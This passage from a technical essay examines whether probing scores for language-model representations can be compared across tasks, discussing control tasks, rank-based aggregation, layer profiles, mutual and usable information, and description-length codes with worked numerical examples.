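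I(z; h) + (D_c − D) + [H(c) − H(z) − I(c; h)].

If the probe falls short by the same amount on both tasks, D_c and D cancel. Zhu and Rudzicz treat the terms in square brackets as a constant, which is reasonable for their purpose of choosing among probes for one representation and one task. But these terms vary across tasks, because the label entropies differ, and across layers, because I(c; h) depends on how well the representation identifies words.

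The mutual information I(c; h) is also far from zero, since even a linear probe predicted 71.2% of the random tags. Subtracting the control score therefore removes some of what the representation contains, along with what the probe memorised. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem with a probe that works by prompting the model. The probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only about 20 points below its score on real ones. By this measure it would be the least selective probe in the study, although another experiment in the study had suggested otherwise. The paper concludes that a probe's score on random labels may not come from the probe alone.

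In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues object to the labels used in control tasks. In English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always gets the same label. The ideal system for such a task is a pure memoriser, so the control is unlike the language task it is supposed to match. They propose scrambling the representation instead of the labels. Zhu and Rudzicz show that the two methods have nearly the same error in theory. Their experiments are less convincing, because the rank correlations between the two methods were only 0.09 to 0.16 across more than 10,000 probe settings in three languages. They call this high agreement because the correlation between accuracy and cross-entropy was about as weak.

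Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of words and that it is unclear how to extend them to sentences. A probe that has memorised a random tag for "run" can use it when "run" appears in the test set, but most sentences don't recur, so memorising a random label for a whole film review would probably not help. With two balanced labels, the probe's control accuracy would be about 50% however much it had memorised. The Llama probe that labelled 95.3% of film-review sentences correctly would then have a selectivity of about 45, against 26.0 for ELMo's part-of-speech probe. The gap would not show that sentiment is better encoded, because the sentence-level control subtracts only chance accuracy.

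Even two word-level tasks can be hard to compare. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 language models for a word's inflection (such as plural or past tense) and its lexeme (the base word, such as "walk" for "walked"). In the early layers, linear probes reached an accuracy of 0.8 or above on both tasks in English, but selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection and close to zero for lexemes.

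Li and Subramani take this as a sign that surface correlations explain most of the lexeme accuracy. They also warn that task difficulty could account for part of the gap, since there are far more lexemes than inflections to choose from. A gap is also likely because matching word forms to lexemes is largely memorisation. The real task therefore closely resembles its control, so selectivity would be low even if the representation identified every word perfectly.

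*Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents control tasks as a standard check on probing accuracy, and *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) applies them to a measure in bits. They help with choosing a probe and checking whether a high score could be mere memorisation. But a difference in selectivity between two tasks also reflects how easy each set of random labels is to learn, and labels drawn from three rules for grammatical heads are probably easier to memorise than labels drawn from 45 tags.

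### Keeping only the order

Some researchers keep only the order of the results and discard the size of the differences. Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2018) did this in *Taskonomy* for 26 computer-vision tasks, such as estimating depth and classifying scenes. They trained a separate network for each task, froze it, and trained small readout networks to solve other tasks from its representations. This method is close to probing, and its scores also can't be compared directly across tasks, because errors in depth and errors in scene classification have no common unit.

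Zamir and colleagues considered rescaling each task's errors to a range from 0 to 1, but rejected this because output quality may not rise at the same rate as error falls. They assumed only that lower error means better output. For each target task, they took every pair of source networks, counted how often one beat the other on held-out images, and turned the counts into ratios. A source that wins on 75% of images and loses on 25% has a ratio of 3. For each target, an eigenvector calculation then combined the ratios into one score per source, with the scores adding up to 1. If the two sources in this example were the only ones, their scores would be 0.75 and 0.25.

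Replacing the error measure with another that ranks the results for each image in the same order leaves these scores unchanged. But two sources could score 0.75 and 0.25 whether both were excellent or both were useless. The method can show which source is best for estimating depth, but not whether depth is easier to recover than scene type. Yet Zamir and colleagues treat the scores as comparable amounts when they add them up across target tasks to choose which networks to train.

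Two win rates reintroduce a baseline and a ceiling to show how well each task was solved. "Gain" is the percentage of images on which the readout beats a network trained from scratch on the same data. "Quality" is the percentage on which it beats a network trained on the task with far more data. Some readouts outperformed these fully trained networks, so the ceiling was not a true upper limit. It was also much weaker on some tasks than on others. On one camera-pose task, the fully trained network beat a simple statistical guess on only 60.2% of images, compared with 99.4% for estimating surface orientation. The same Quality score is therefore less impressive on the pose task.

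Benchmarks for text embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole passages, use ranks to combine tasks with different metrics. *MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025) ranks models by Borda count, a voting method in which each task ranks all the models and a model earns more points the higher it is placed. On the benchmark's 132 multilingual tasks, multilingual-mpnet-base came sixth with 830 points, ahead of multilingual-e5-small with 784, although its average score was lower (52.0 against 55.5). The two orderings can differ because a Borda count, unlike an average, depends only on how many models are ahead of a given model on each task, not on how far ahead they are.

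Ranking models avoids the problem of units, but the result depends on which models are included. Suppose models A, B and C finish in that order on three tasks and in the order B, C, A on two others. If first place earns two points and second place earns one, B wins with 7 points to A's 6. If C is removed, A wins because it beats B on three of the five tasks.

How ranks or scores are combined also matters. Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov (2026), in *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks*, point out that averaging scores assumes the metrics are comparable. They reranked the models on this benchmark using 15 schemes and several selections of datasets, and found that only a few models stayed near the top across tasks.

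All of these rankings compare models, treating each task as a vote. They could also be used to compare one model's results across tasks, for example if it ranked second of twelve on sentiment and ninth on translation. Those ranks would fairly describe its strengths relative to the other models, but a model could rank first on translation while storing very little about it, if the other eleven stored even less.

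### Comparing where in the network scores rise

Researchers can also compare the layers at which different tasks become solvable. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, did this for eight language tasks, all scored by F1. They trained a series of probes on BERT. The first could use only the word vectors that enter the network, and each later probe could also use one more layer. If Δ(ℓ) is the gain in score from adding layer ℓ, the "expected layer" is

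Σ ℓ·Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ).

Suppose accuracy is 60% without any layers and 80%, 85% and 90% after one, two and three. The gains are 20, 5 and 5 points, so the expected layer is (1×20 + 2×5 + 3×5)/30 = 1.5. Multiplying every score by ten or adding a constant doesn't change the expected layer, just as it doesn't change the timing of the fastest rise in Wang and colleagues' study. Switching to a nonlinearly related metric can change either one. For a task with two balanced labels and symmetric errors, converting the same accuracies to bits raises the expected layer to 1.78.

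Tenney and colleagues also trained a probe on a weighted sum of all the layers, then used the learned weights to average the layer numbers. They call this average the centre of gravity. They report that on both measures BERT appeared to follow the order of a traditional language-processing system: parts of speech first, then grammatical structure, then the roles that words play in an event, then which expressions refer to the same thing. They describe the work as exploratory.

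Later studies found problems with both measures. The learned weights depend on the length of each layer's vectors as well as their content. If one layer's vectors are a tenth as long as another's, the probe needs ten times the weight for them to contribute equally. Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, found that the lengths vary greatly between layers in XLNet, a relative of BERT. When they probed each layer separately, linguistic information was concentrated earlier in XLNet than in BERT, and later in ELECTRA, another relative. The order found in BERT therefore can't be used to predict where other models hold the same information.

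A task's expected layer depends on the examples in the dataset. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, grouped examples by context length, the number of words a probe must consider. In every group, BERT's expected layer was lower for grammatical dependencies than for named entities. But the order appeared to reverse when the dependency examples all had long contexts and the entity examples had short ones. By varying the mix of context lengths, the researchers could produce 196 orderings of seven tasks. They recommend comparing tasks within each range of lengths or giving both tasks the same mix.

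Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, question whether an average layer number means anything. Layers are ordered, but the step from layer 1 to layer 2 need not be equivalent to the step from layer 20 to layer 21. Gains on the tasks most concerned with meaning were also spread across the whole network, so an average does not locate them. The correlation with the traditional pipeline order was 0.933 for the expected layer but only 0.319 for the centre of gravity, which was not statistically significant. Niu and colleagues conclude that the evidence for a pipeline is inconclusive at best.

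The idea that language models process grammar before meaning has survived these criticisms. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes it as an emerging consensus and partly confirms it with a method based on the geometry of representations. If researchers control for context length and similar factors, layer profiles can support a claim that one property becomes readable earlier than another in a particular model. They don't measure how much the model stores, because dividing by the total gain removes the size of the gain. A task whose score rises from 40 to 45 can have the same expected layer as one whose score rises from 40 to 95.

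## Information that is present and information that can be extracted

Rescaled scores, ranks and layer profiles all discard the amount of information, but measurements in bits preserve it. One could therefore object that bits are already a common scale, and that researchers only need to convert their scores to bits.

The objection leaves open which quantity to measure in bits. The obvious candidate is mutual information, which assumes an observer with unlimited skill.

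### Why mutual information depends only on the task

A model computes its representation h from the input x and nothing else. According to the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, such a computation can't add information about a label z:

I(z; h) ≤ I(z; x).

Suppose that different inputs always produce different representations. Then x can in principle be recovered from h. This recovery is also a computation, so the same inequality gives I(z; x) ≤ I(z; h). Combined with I(z; h) ≤ I(z; x), this means the two quantities are equal.

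Pimentel and colleagues give this proof for BERT in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They assume that no two sentences share a representation. Sentences can be listed one by one, while the possible vectors form a continuum, so the probability of two sentences having exactly the same vector would be zero. They ignore the rounding that computers do.

The result means that mutual information cannot be used to compare what a model stores about different tasks, because I(z; x) does not depend on the model. If the input always determines the label, I(z; x) equals the label entropy. Every model with one-to-one representations would then hold 3.32 bits about any task with ten balanced labels and 1 bit about any task with two, regardless of how well it was trained.

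The assumption now has a proof behind it for the type of model that includes GPT and Llama. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, show that such models almost surely give different prompts different last-token representations ("injective" means that no two inputs share an output). The proof has three main steps:

1. Take two prompts and treat the squared distance between their representations as a function of the model's weights. The model's components are smooth in a strong sense (real-analytic), so this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume.
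2. For any two prompts, some setting of the weights separates them, so the function is not zero everywhere. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore have no chance of making the prompts collide. The number of prompts up to a given length is finite, so the same is true of all pairs together.
3. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend the space of weights, but it can't squeeze a region with volume into a set without any. Training therefore almost surely never produces a collision.

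The theorem covers the last token's vector alone, which many sentiment probes use. It also covers models with random weights, so an untrained Llama would hold as much mutual information about sentiment as a trained one.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions among 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the two closest representations were 0.62 apart, compared with a collision threshold of 0.000001. They then recovered prompts from GPT-2 Small by trying candidate tokens one position at a time until the representations matched. The method took 28 seconds on average for a 20-token prompt and made no errors, but it needed the vectors at every position.

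They conclude that when a probe fails, the information is not missing. At least for labels that the input determines, this settles a question that Liu and colleagues left open about low scores. Scores are low because the probe is too weak or has too little training data. But this also means that almost everything in the prompt is present in the hidden states. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), recovery has one correct answer, and the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

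### What finite precision changes

Real models store each number in a limited number of bits, often 16. A vector of 4,096 such numbers can take at most 2^65,536 values. Llama 3.1 8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, or roughly 17 bits per token, so there are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible vectors, and some prompts must share the same vector. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) gives a related bound on outputs. If a model can't distinguish numbers closer than ε, and its input vectors have d entries between −r and r, prompts of m vectors can lead to at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) different output sequences.

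Most of those prompts are gibberish, so in practice it matters more whether collisions happen in ordinary text. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) tested Llama and Qwen models on prompts drawn from film reviews and web pages. He found none at 16 bits per number, or after rounding the representations to 8 bits. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided in Llama 3.1 8B, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions with 4-bit models, but they rounded the weights and left the representations at higher precision.

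Representations of repetitive text become hard to tell apart at much shorter lengths. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transformers need glasses!* that if a prompt ends in a repeated token, adding one more copy changes the last representation less and less as the prompt grows, provided that the influence of position fades with distance. They asked Gemma 7B to count the 1s in a string of 1s. At around 50 digits, the representations with and without an extra 1 differed by little more than rounding error. Varying the digits delayed the effect, and in a copying task, a comma after every third digit kept the representations distinct.

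So a model can lose information about how many ones it has read. Mutual information still doesn't work as a scale, because a collision loses information about the label only if the colliding prompts have different labels. Two positive film reviews could share a representation without any loss of information about sentiment. Tests at normal precision found no collisions on ordinary text, so mutual information there still reflects the task and not the model.

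In practice, estimates of mutual information differ between models because a probe's cross-entropy gives only a lower bound on it. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. In six of eleven languages, they still extracted slightly less information about parts of speech from BERT than from fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context. The largest shortfall was 0.13 bits, in Turkish. If each BERT representation identifies its word, as they assume, the true mutual information can't be lower for BERT. They attribute the shortfalls to limited training data. Their estimates measure how much information particular probes learned to extract, so a useful scale has to specify the probes.

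### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) begins with a message encrypted using RSA, a common scheme. Someone with the public key and unlimited computing power could recover the plain text, so the encrypted and plain versions have the same mutual information with any label, such as the message's topic. Yet no ordinary text classifier could learn anything from the encrypted version.

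Their solution is to name the predictors that the observer may use. A predictive family V is a set of functions, each of which takes an input and returns a probability for every possible label. Write f[h](z) for the probability that a predictor f gives to the correct label z after seeing h. The uncertainty left after seeing the representation is the lowest average cross-entropy that any member of the family can achieve:

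H_V(z | h) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[h](z).

(Strictly, it is the lowest value the family can approach.) H_V(z) is the same quantity when the predictor gets a blank input. Usable information, also called V-information, is the difference:

I_V(h → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z | h).

The family must also include predictors that ignore their input. If one member can output a certain distribution for some input, another must output that distribution for every input. A linear probe with a constant term can do this by setting its other weights to zero. This condition guarantees that usable information is never negative, and that it is zero when h and z are unrelated. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

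A small example shows how much the probe family matters. Suppose a representation consists of two digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. In task 1, the label matches the first digit 90% of the time. In task 2, the label is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same.

| | Linear probes | Probes with a hidden layer | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
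| Task 2 | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

No weighted sum of the two digits helps with task 2, so the best linear probe gives both labels a probability of 50%. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the answer. Changing the probe family therefore reverses the ranking of the tasks, even though the representation, data and unit stay the same.

Suppose the model's next layer compares the digits and stores the result as a third number. The usable information for linear probes then rises from 0 to 1 bit on task 2, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit. Xu and colleagues see this as an advantage because it explains how a network can make information more useful without adding any. Usable information also depends on the model, as a measure of what the model stores should.

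Usable information is also easier to estimate. Estimators of mutual information are unreliable for large vectors, whereas Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the error in estimating usable information. The limit is tighter for simpler families and larger samples. For typical families, quadrupling the number of examples roughly halves it.

### Comparing datasets in bits

Ethayarajh and colleagues used this measure to compare datasets that have different labels. SNLI and MultiNLI contain pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. CoLA contains single sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. For each dataset, the procedure was:

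1. Fine-tune one copy of BERT to predict the labels from the text.
2. Fine-tune another copy on the same labels with every text replaced by an empty string. This copy can learn only how common each label is.
3. On new examples, subtract the average cross-entropy of the first copy from that of the second.

They also calculated the difference for each example and called it pointwise V-information. Suppose a dataset has three equally common labels. The copy that sees no text gives the correct label a probability of 1/3, for a loss of 1.585 bits. If the copy that sees the text gives it 90%, the loss is 0.152 bits, and the pointwise value is 1.43 bits. If that copy gives it only 10%, the value is −1.74 bits, because reading the text made the prediction worse. A single example can have a negative value, although usable information as a whole cannot.

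By this measure, SNLI contained the most information that BERT could use, followed by MultiNLI and then CoLA. The researchers argue that bits allow standardised comparisons across datasets because the measure accounts for label entropy. As further evidence, they report that predictions began to go wrong at a pointwise value of about 0.5 bits in all three datasets. They say a performance metric could not have revealed this pattern, because the datasets have different labels.

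The comparison between SNLI and MultiNLI is convincing because both use the same three labels, but CoLA has only two. The average pointwise values for SNLI's labels were 1.06, 1.19 and 1.31 bits, while the average for a two-label dataset cannot exceed 1 bit. CoLA would therefore have scored below SNLI even if BERT had labelled every sentence perfectly. The researchers define difficulty as a lack of usable information, but this gap is partly due to CoLA's labels containing less information in the first place.

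The shared threshold is also weaker evidence than it seems. With three balanced labels, a prediction must be right if the correct label has a probability above 1/2 (0.585 bits) and wrong if the probability is below 1/3 (0 bits), so the threshold must lie between 0 and 0.585 bits for any such dataset. With two balanced labels, the threshold is exactly 0. With ten balanced labels, an example could have a pointwise value of 2 bits and still be misclassified, because the correct label would have a probability of 40% and a wrong one could have 60%. Agreement among datasets with two or three labels is therefore no reason to expect the same threshold on tasks with many labels.

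These figures also differ from what a probe measures. Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tuned all of BERT's weights, so its representations changed to suit each dataset. The figures therefore show how much a model like BERT can learn to extract from the text, not how much BERT's original representations already made available. To measure that, researchers keep the model frozen and apply the same formula, with the model's representations as h and a chosen set of probes as V.

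Usable information works best as a measure when the labels stay fixed and only the input changes. In a dataset of social media posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the full text contained 0.724 bits of information that BERT could use. When they kept only 50 potentially offensive words, 0.490 bits remained. Both figures are reductions in the same label entropy, so we can say that those words account for about two thirds of the information BERT could use.

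In *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), Frey and Ethayarajh repeat the broader argument that bits of usable information can be compared across datasets as long as the predictive family is the same. They caution that the definition refers to the best predictor in the family, which training a large language model is not guaranteed to find. The estimate may therefore be too low, and by different amounts for different tasks.

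### Bits or a share of the label entropy

Even perfect estimates could be reported either in bits or as the share of the task's uncertainty that the probe removed, which is the number of bits divided by the label entropy. These two measures can rank tasks in opposite orders.

A probe that is 90% accurate on two balanced labels provides 0.53 bits out of 1, as before. A probe that is 70% accurate on ten balanced labels, with errors spread evenly over the wrong labels, provides 1.49 bits out of 3.32, like task B in the rescaling example. The second probe provides nearly three times as much information as the first, but a smaller share of the information in its labels.

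The same reversal appears in Pimentel and colleagues' results for English. They probed multilingual BERT for parts of speech and for dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on.

| Task | Label entropy | Uncertainty left | Information | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two balanced labels, 90% accuracy | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 bits | 53% |
| Ten balanced labels, 70% accuracy | 3.32 | 1.83 | 1.49 bits | 45% |
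| BERT, parts of speech | 3.61 | 0.23 | 3.38 bits | 94% |
| BERT, dependency labels | 4.48 | 0.45 | 4.03 bits | 90% |

In all eleven languages, the probes extracted more bits about dependency labels. In ten of the eleven, they removed a larger share of the uncertainty about parts of speech. Korean was the exception. (The dependency probes also had an advantage, since they received the representations of both words.)

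Both answers are correct, so the choice depends on what "stores more" means. If it refers to a quantity, bits are the appropriate measure, but the number of bits depends partly on how the dataset's designers defined the labels. Splitting "noun" into singular and plural nouns raises the label entropy, so a model that already distinguished them would seem to store more about parts of speech.

The total also depends on what counts as one example. BERT's 3.38 bits of part-of-speech information are for a single word, while a film review's sentiment carries at most 1 bit for the whole text. Multiplying the part-of-speech figure by 20 gives about 68 bits for a 20-word sentence, but the real total would be lower because neighbouring tags partly predict each other.

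A share partly avoids both problems, and it suits the question of how completely a representation determines a task's labels. But it treats removing half of a tiny uncertainty as equal to removing half of a large one. If 1% of examples have a rare label, the label entropy is only 0.08 bits, so a probe that removes half of it provides 0.04 bits. A share also penalizes the model for unpredictable labels, as does a score rescaled with 100 as the ceiling.

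Frey and Ethayarajh studied whether the text of product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace, had become more informative about the choices AI shopping agents would make. After ChatGPT's release, usable information rose by 0.143 bits, which would look negligible if they had not also reported that it was over 40% of the largest possible increase.

### Numerical labels

When labels are numbers, a probe has to output a probability density instead of a list of probabilities. The usual choice is a normal distribution centred on the probe's prediction. The result then depends on how the probe family sets the width of that distribution.

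Xu and colleagues consider linear predictors whose distribution has a fixed variance of 1/2. The cross-entropy of such a predictor, in natural-logarithm units, is the squared error plus a constant. Without the representation, the best prediction is the average, and the expected squared error is the variance of the labels. With the representation, it is the share of that variance left unexplained. The constant cancels, which leaves

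I_V(h → z) = R² × variance of z.

Suppose a linear probe predicts the heights of trees from written descriptions. The heights have a variance of 4 square metres, and R² is 0.75. Usable information is 0.75 × 4 = 3 units, or 4.3 bits. Converting the heights to centimetres leaves R² the same but raises the variance to 40,000 square centimetres, so usable information becomes 30,000 units, or about 43,000 bits. This is 10,000 times as much, although the model stores the same information about height as before.

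The cause is the fixed width. A variance of 1/2 means an uncertainty of about 70 centimetres when the labels are in metres and 7 millimetres when they are in centimetres, so the two calculations use different families. Researchers could convert the width along with the labels, but they would still need a reason for choosing it.

If the probe can fit the width to the data, this problem disappears. The lowest cross-entropy for a normal distribution with variance s² is ½ log₂(2πe s²). Without the representation, s² is the variance of the labels, and with it, s² is (1 − R²) times that variance. Subtracting one from the other gives

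I_V(h → z) = −½ log₂(1 − R²),

which is 1 bit for the trees in either unit. The same formula converted R² to bits earlier, but only for data with a joint normal distribution. Here the data can have any distribution, because the formula describes only what this family can use.

With a fitted width, numerical and categorical tasks can be scored on one scale. An R² of 0.75 counts the same as perfect accuracy on two balanced labels, and an R² of 0.99 the same as perfect accuracy on ten. These equivalences are consistent but hard to interpret, because it is unclear whether halving the typical error in a tree's height is as much knowledge as telling every good review from every bad one. The score for a numerical task also rises without limit as R² approaches 1. Dividing it by the label entropy doesn't give a meaningful share, because the entropy of a continuous quantity depends on its units and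 can be negative.

A numerical label can also be restated in more complex ways than changing its units. A probe for a word's frequency and a probe for the logarithm of that frequency will usually have different R² values, and so different amounts of usable information, even though each quantity can be calculated from the other.

### Whether two tasks can share a predictive family

Comparing two tasks in bits of usable information requires the same V for both. Taken literally, this is impossible when the tasks have different labels, because V is a set of functions that return probabilities for particular labels. For example, a function that returns probabilities for "positive" and "negative" cannot predict parts of speech.

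In practice, researchers use the same probe design for each task and change the output layer. For each label, a standard linear probe has one weight per number in the representation, plus a constant. With vectors of 4,096 numbers, a probe has 8,194 adjustable values for two sentiment labels and 184,365 for 45 part-of-speech tags. Both probes are linear, but they may not be equally powerful. The second has more values to fit and more opportunities to overfit. Parameter counts alone can't show whether the probes are equally powerful, though, because both have the same number of weights per label.

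Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly*, used a method that happens to leave the output layer unchanged. They prompted language models with a few solved examples and turned every label into a number, so the answer was always a single token from the model's own vocabulary. A second prompt contained the same answers with the texts left blank. In place of the pointwise value from fine-tuning, they used the difference between the model's two log-probabilities for the correct answer. A model could therefore keep the same weights and output layer across seven datasets, including CoLA, SNLI and a set of medical texts.

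They again found that predictions went wrong at similar values across datasets, but they caution that the values are meaningful only relative to one another. For example, in their results GPT-3 was right on 72% of CoLA examples, with an average of 1.2 bits when right and −7.7 bits when wrong, which implies an average of about −1.3 bits per example. On MultiNLI, it was right on 73%, but the same calculation gives about +0.9 bits.

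True usable information can't be negative, because the best predictor in a family could always ignore the text. A prompted model has not been optimised in that way, so its estimate can be negative, and on CoLA it often gave high probability to wrong answers. The blank-prompt baseline was also inaccurate. With three balanced labels and an accurate baseline, no example can provide more than 1.585 bits, but GPT-3's correct answers on MultiNLI averaged 2.6. The blank prompt must have led the model to give those answers a probability well below one third. Sharing an output layer made the predictors more alike, but it lost the calibration needed to interpret the scores as bits of information.

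A looser standard, naming the recipe along with the scores, may be enough for some purposes. Researchers could say "with linear probes, this representation makes 0.5 bits available about sentiment and 3 bits about parts of speech". That claim is true or false as it stands. It becomes misleading if they leave out "with linear probes", because another recipe might reverse the order, as it did with the two digits.

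### Limiting the data instead of the predictor

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, consider restricting probes to a simple type arbitrary. They prefer to limit the number of labelled examples a probe may learn from. On this view, information is easy to extract from a representation if a learner with no prior knowledge of the task needs only a few examples to start using it.

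Their measure, Bayesian mutual information, describes a learner that starts with prior beliefs and updates them after seeing N examples:

I(h → z | N examples) = H(z | N examples) − H(z | h, N examples).

Each H is the average number of bits needed to encode the true labels using the learner's current forecasts. Those forecasts are made without the representation in the first term and with it in the second. Pimentel and Cotterell set up their probes so that the representation does not affect the forecasts before training, so the value starts at zero. As N grows, the value approaches mutual information if the true relationship is among those the learner considers possible. Otherwise, under suitable conditions, it approaches the usable information for the learner's family of predictors.

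In between, Bayesian mutual information can be negative. Suppose two fair coins are independent, but a learner believes they match two thirds of the time. Before seeing the first coin, the learner gives the second coin's true outcome a probability of 1/2, for a surprisal of 1 bit. After seeing it, the learner gives the true outcome a probability of 2/3 half the time and 1/3 the other half, for an average surprisal of 1.085 bits. The Bayesian mutual information is therefore 1 − 1.085 = −0.085 bits, although the true mutual information is 0.

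Pimentel and Cotterell found something similar when they probed for English dependency labels. With very little training data, probes using representations from BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, made worse predictions than the label frequencies alone. Probes using the smaller fastText vectors already did better than the frequencies. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, since large vectors contain many accidental patterns that a probe can learn. With more data, ALBERT made the most information available in English.

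Pimentel and Cotterell drew such curves for both grammatical tasks in four languages, using 50 training-set sizes that ranged from one example to the whole collection. The part-of-speech curves for English, Basque and Turkish had nearly levelled off by the end, but their dependency-label curves had not. Pimentel and Cotterell suggest that either dependency labelling is inherently harder or the representations encode the necessary information in a form that is harder to extract. Comparing what a model stores about the two tasks would require distinguishing between these explanations, which the curves can't do.

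The curves also don't give a single ranking of the tasks, because they can cross. Suppose a probe has gained 0.7 bits about sentiment and 0.4 about parts of speech after 100 examples, but 0.8 and 3.4 after 100,000. "100 examples" is also ambiguous, because a hundred labelled reviews provide a hundred sentiment labels but thousands of part-of-speech tags. Description length avoids picking a single point by adding up the bits needed to encode the labels along the whole curve.

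## Description length as a measure of information and effort

Description length reflects both how well a probe eventually predicts and how many labelled examples it needs to reach that level. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed it as a replacement for probing accuracy, treating probing as a problem of sending a message.

Description length is the length of a hypothetical message in which a sender transmits a dataset's labels to a receiver. Both have the representations, but only the sender has the labels, and the message should use as few bits as possible. With K possible labels, a uniform code, which ignores the representations, takes log₂ K bits per label. A probe can shorten the message, because a label to which it gives probability p takes only −log₂ p bits. But the receiver can't decode the message without the same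 probe, so the total has to include the bits needed to convey the probe. Voita and Titov give two ways to calculate this total.

### The online code

The sender and receiver agree in advance on the probe's design, training procedure and random seed. They divide the dataset into blocks and proceed as follows:

1. The sender transmits the first block of labels with the uniform code.
2. Both sides train the same probe on that block.
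3. The sender uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block.
4. Both sides retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far, then return to step 3 until the receiver has every label.

The receiver can reproduce the probe at each step, so the sender never has to transmit its weights. If the first block has t₁ labels, there are S blocks, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i of them, the total length is

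L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels of block i+1 | representations of block i+1),

where the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1. Voita and Titov's first block is 0.1% of the data. The amount sent then roughly doubles at each step, so the last block is half the dataset.

Suppose a dataset has 1,600 film reviews with two possible labels, and researchers compare two representations of them.

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Bits with representation A | Bits with representation B |
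|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | Nothing | 100 × 1.0 = 100 | 100 × 1.0 = 100 |
| 101–200 | First 100 | 100 × 0.5 = 50 | 100 × 1.0 = 100 |
| 201–400 | First 200 | 200 × 0.4 = 80 | 200 × 0.9 = 180 |
| 401–800 | First 400 | 400 × 0.4 = 160 | 400 × 0.7 = 280 |
| 801–1,600 | First 800 | 800 × 0.4 = 320 | 800 × 0.4 = 320 |
| Total | | 710 | 980 |

By the last block, the probe predicts equally well from either representation. If both sides had started with that final probe, each message would have taken 1,600 × 0.4 = 640 bits. The other 70 bits for A and 340 for B come from poor predictions in the early blocks, when the probe was still learning.

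Voita and Titov also report compression, which is the length of the uniform code divided by the length achieved, so a compression of 1 means the probe did not shorten the code. The uniform code takes 1,600 bits here, so compression is 2.3 for A and 1.6 for B.

### The variational code

The second method includes the probe explicitly in the message. Sending its exact weights would be wasteful. The probe in Voita and Titov's main experiment has about 2 million weights, which would take 33 million bits at 16 bits each, over six times the length of the uniform code for all the labels.

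The variational code is shorter because most weights don't need to be exact. The two sides agree on a prior distribution α over possible weights, and training produces a narrower distribution β, which covers the weights that predict well. The length is

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − average over β of Σ log₂ p(zᵢ | hᵢ).

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from α to β, is the number of bits needed to encode the probe, and the second is the number needed to encode the labels. Suppose the prior for one weight is uniform between −1 and 1. If any value in a range of width 0.5 works equally well, specifying the range takes log₂(2/0.5) = 2 bits. A range of width 0.002 takes about 10 bits, and if any value between −1 and 1 works, no bits are needed.

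Training minimises the sum of the two terms, so extra complexity in the probe must save more bits in encoding the labels than it adds to the description of the probe. A rule that is hard to learn needs many precisely set weights, which lengthens the variational code just as slow learning lengthens the online code.

### Real tags and random tags

Voita and Titov first tested both codes on ELMo, using part-of-speech tags and the control task in which each word has a fixed random tag. Their probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units, and the dataset had 950,028 training words and 45 tags. Code lengths are in kilobits (kbits) of 1,024 bits.

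| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Online code, real / random tags | Compression, real / random tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 | 29.5 / 16.9 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 | 53.1 / 9.9 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 | 44.3 / 7.1 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones but needed a much longer code for them. The word vectors at this layer ignore context, which is needed to predict some real tags but never random ones. The code for random tags is longer because a probe has to learn them one word at a time, whereas similar words tend to share real tags.

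The variational code was also shorter for real tags at layer 0, at 163 kbits compared with 267 kbits for random tags. This method also removes units that the probe doesn't need. After training, the two hidden layers had 33 and 49 units for real tags, compared with 214 and 137 for random ones.

In eight of ten probe designs, accuracy at layer 0 was higher on the random tags than on the real ones, while the real tags had the shorter code in all ten. Voita and Titov count accuracy as wrong in those eight cases. That is right if the question is how easily a probe can learn the tags, but the word vectors do contain enough information to recover most of the random tags.

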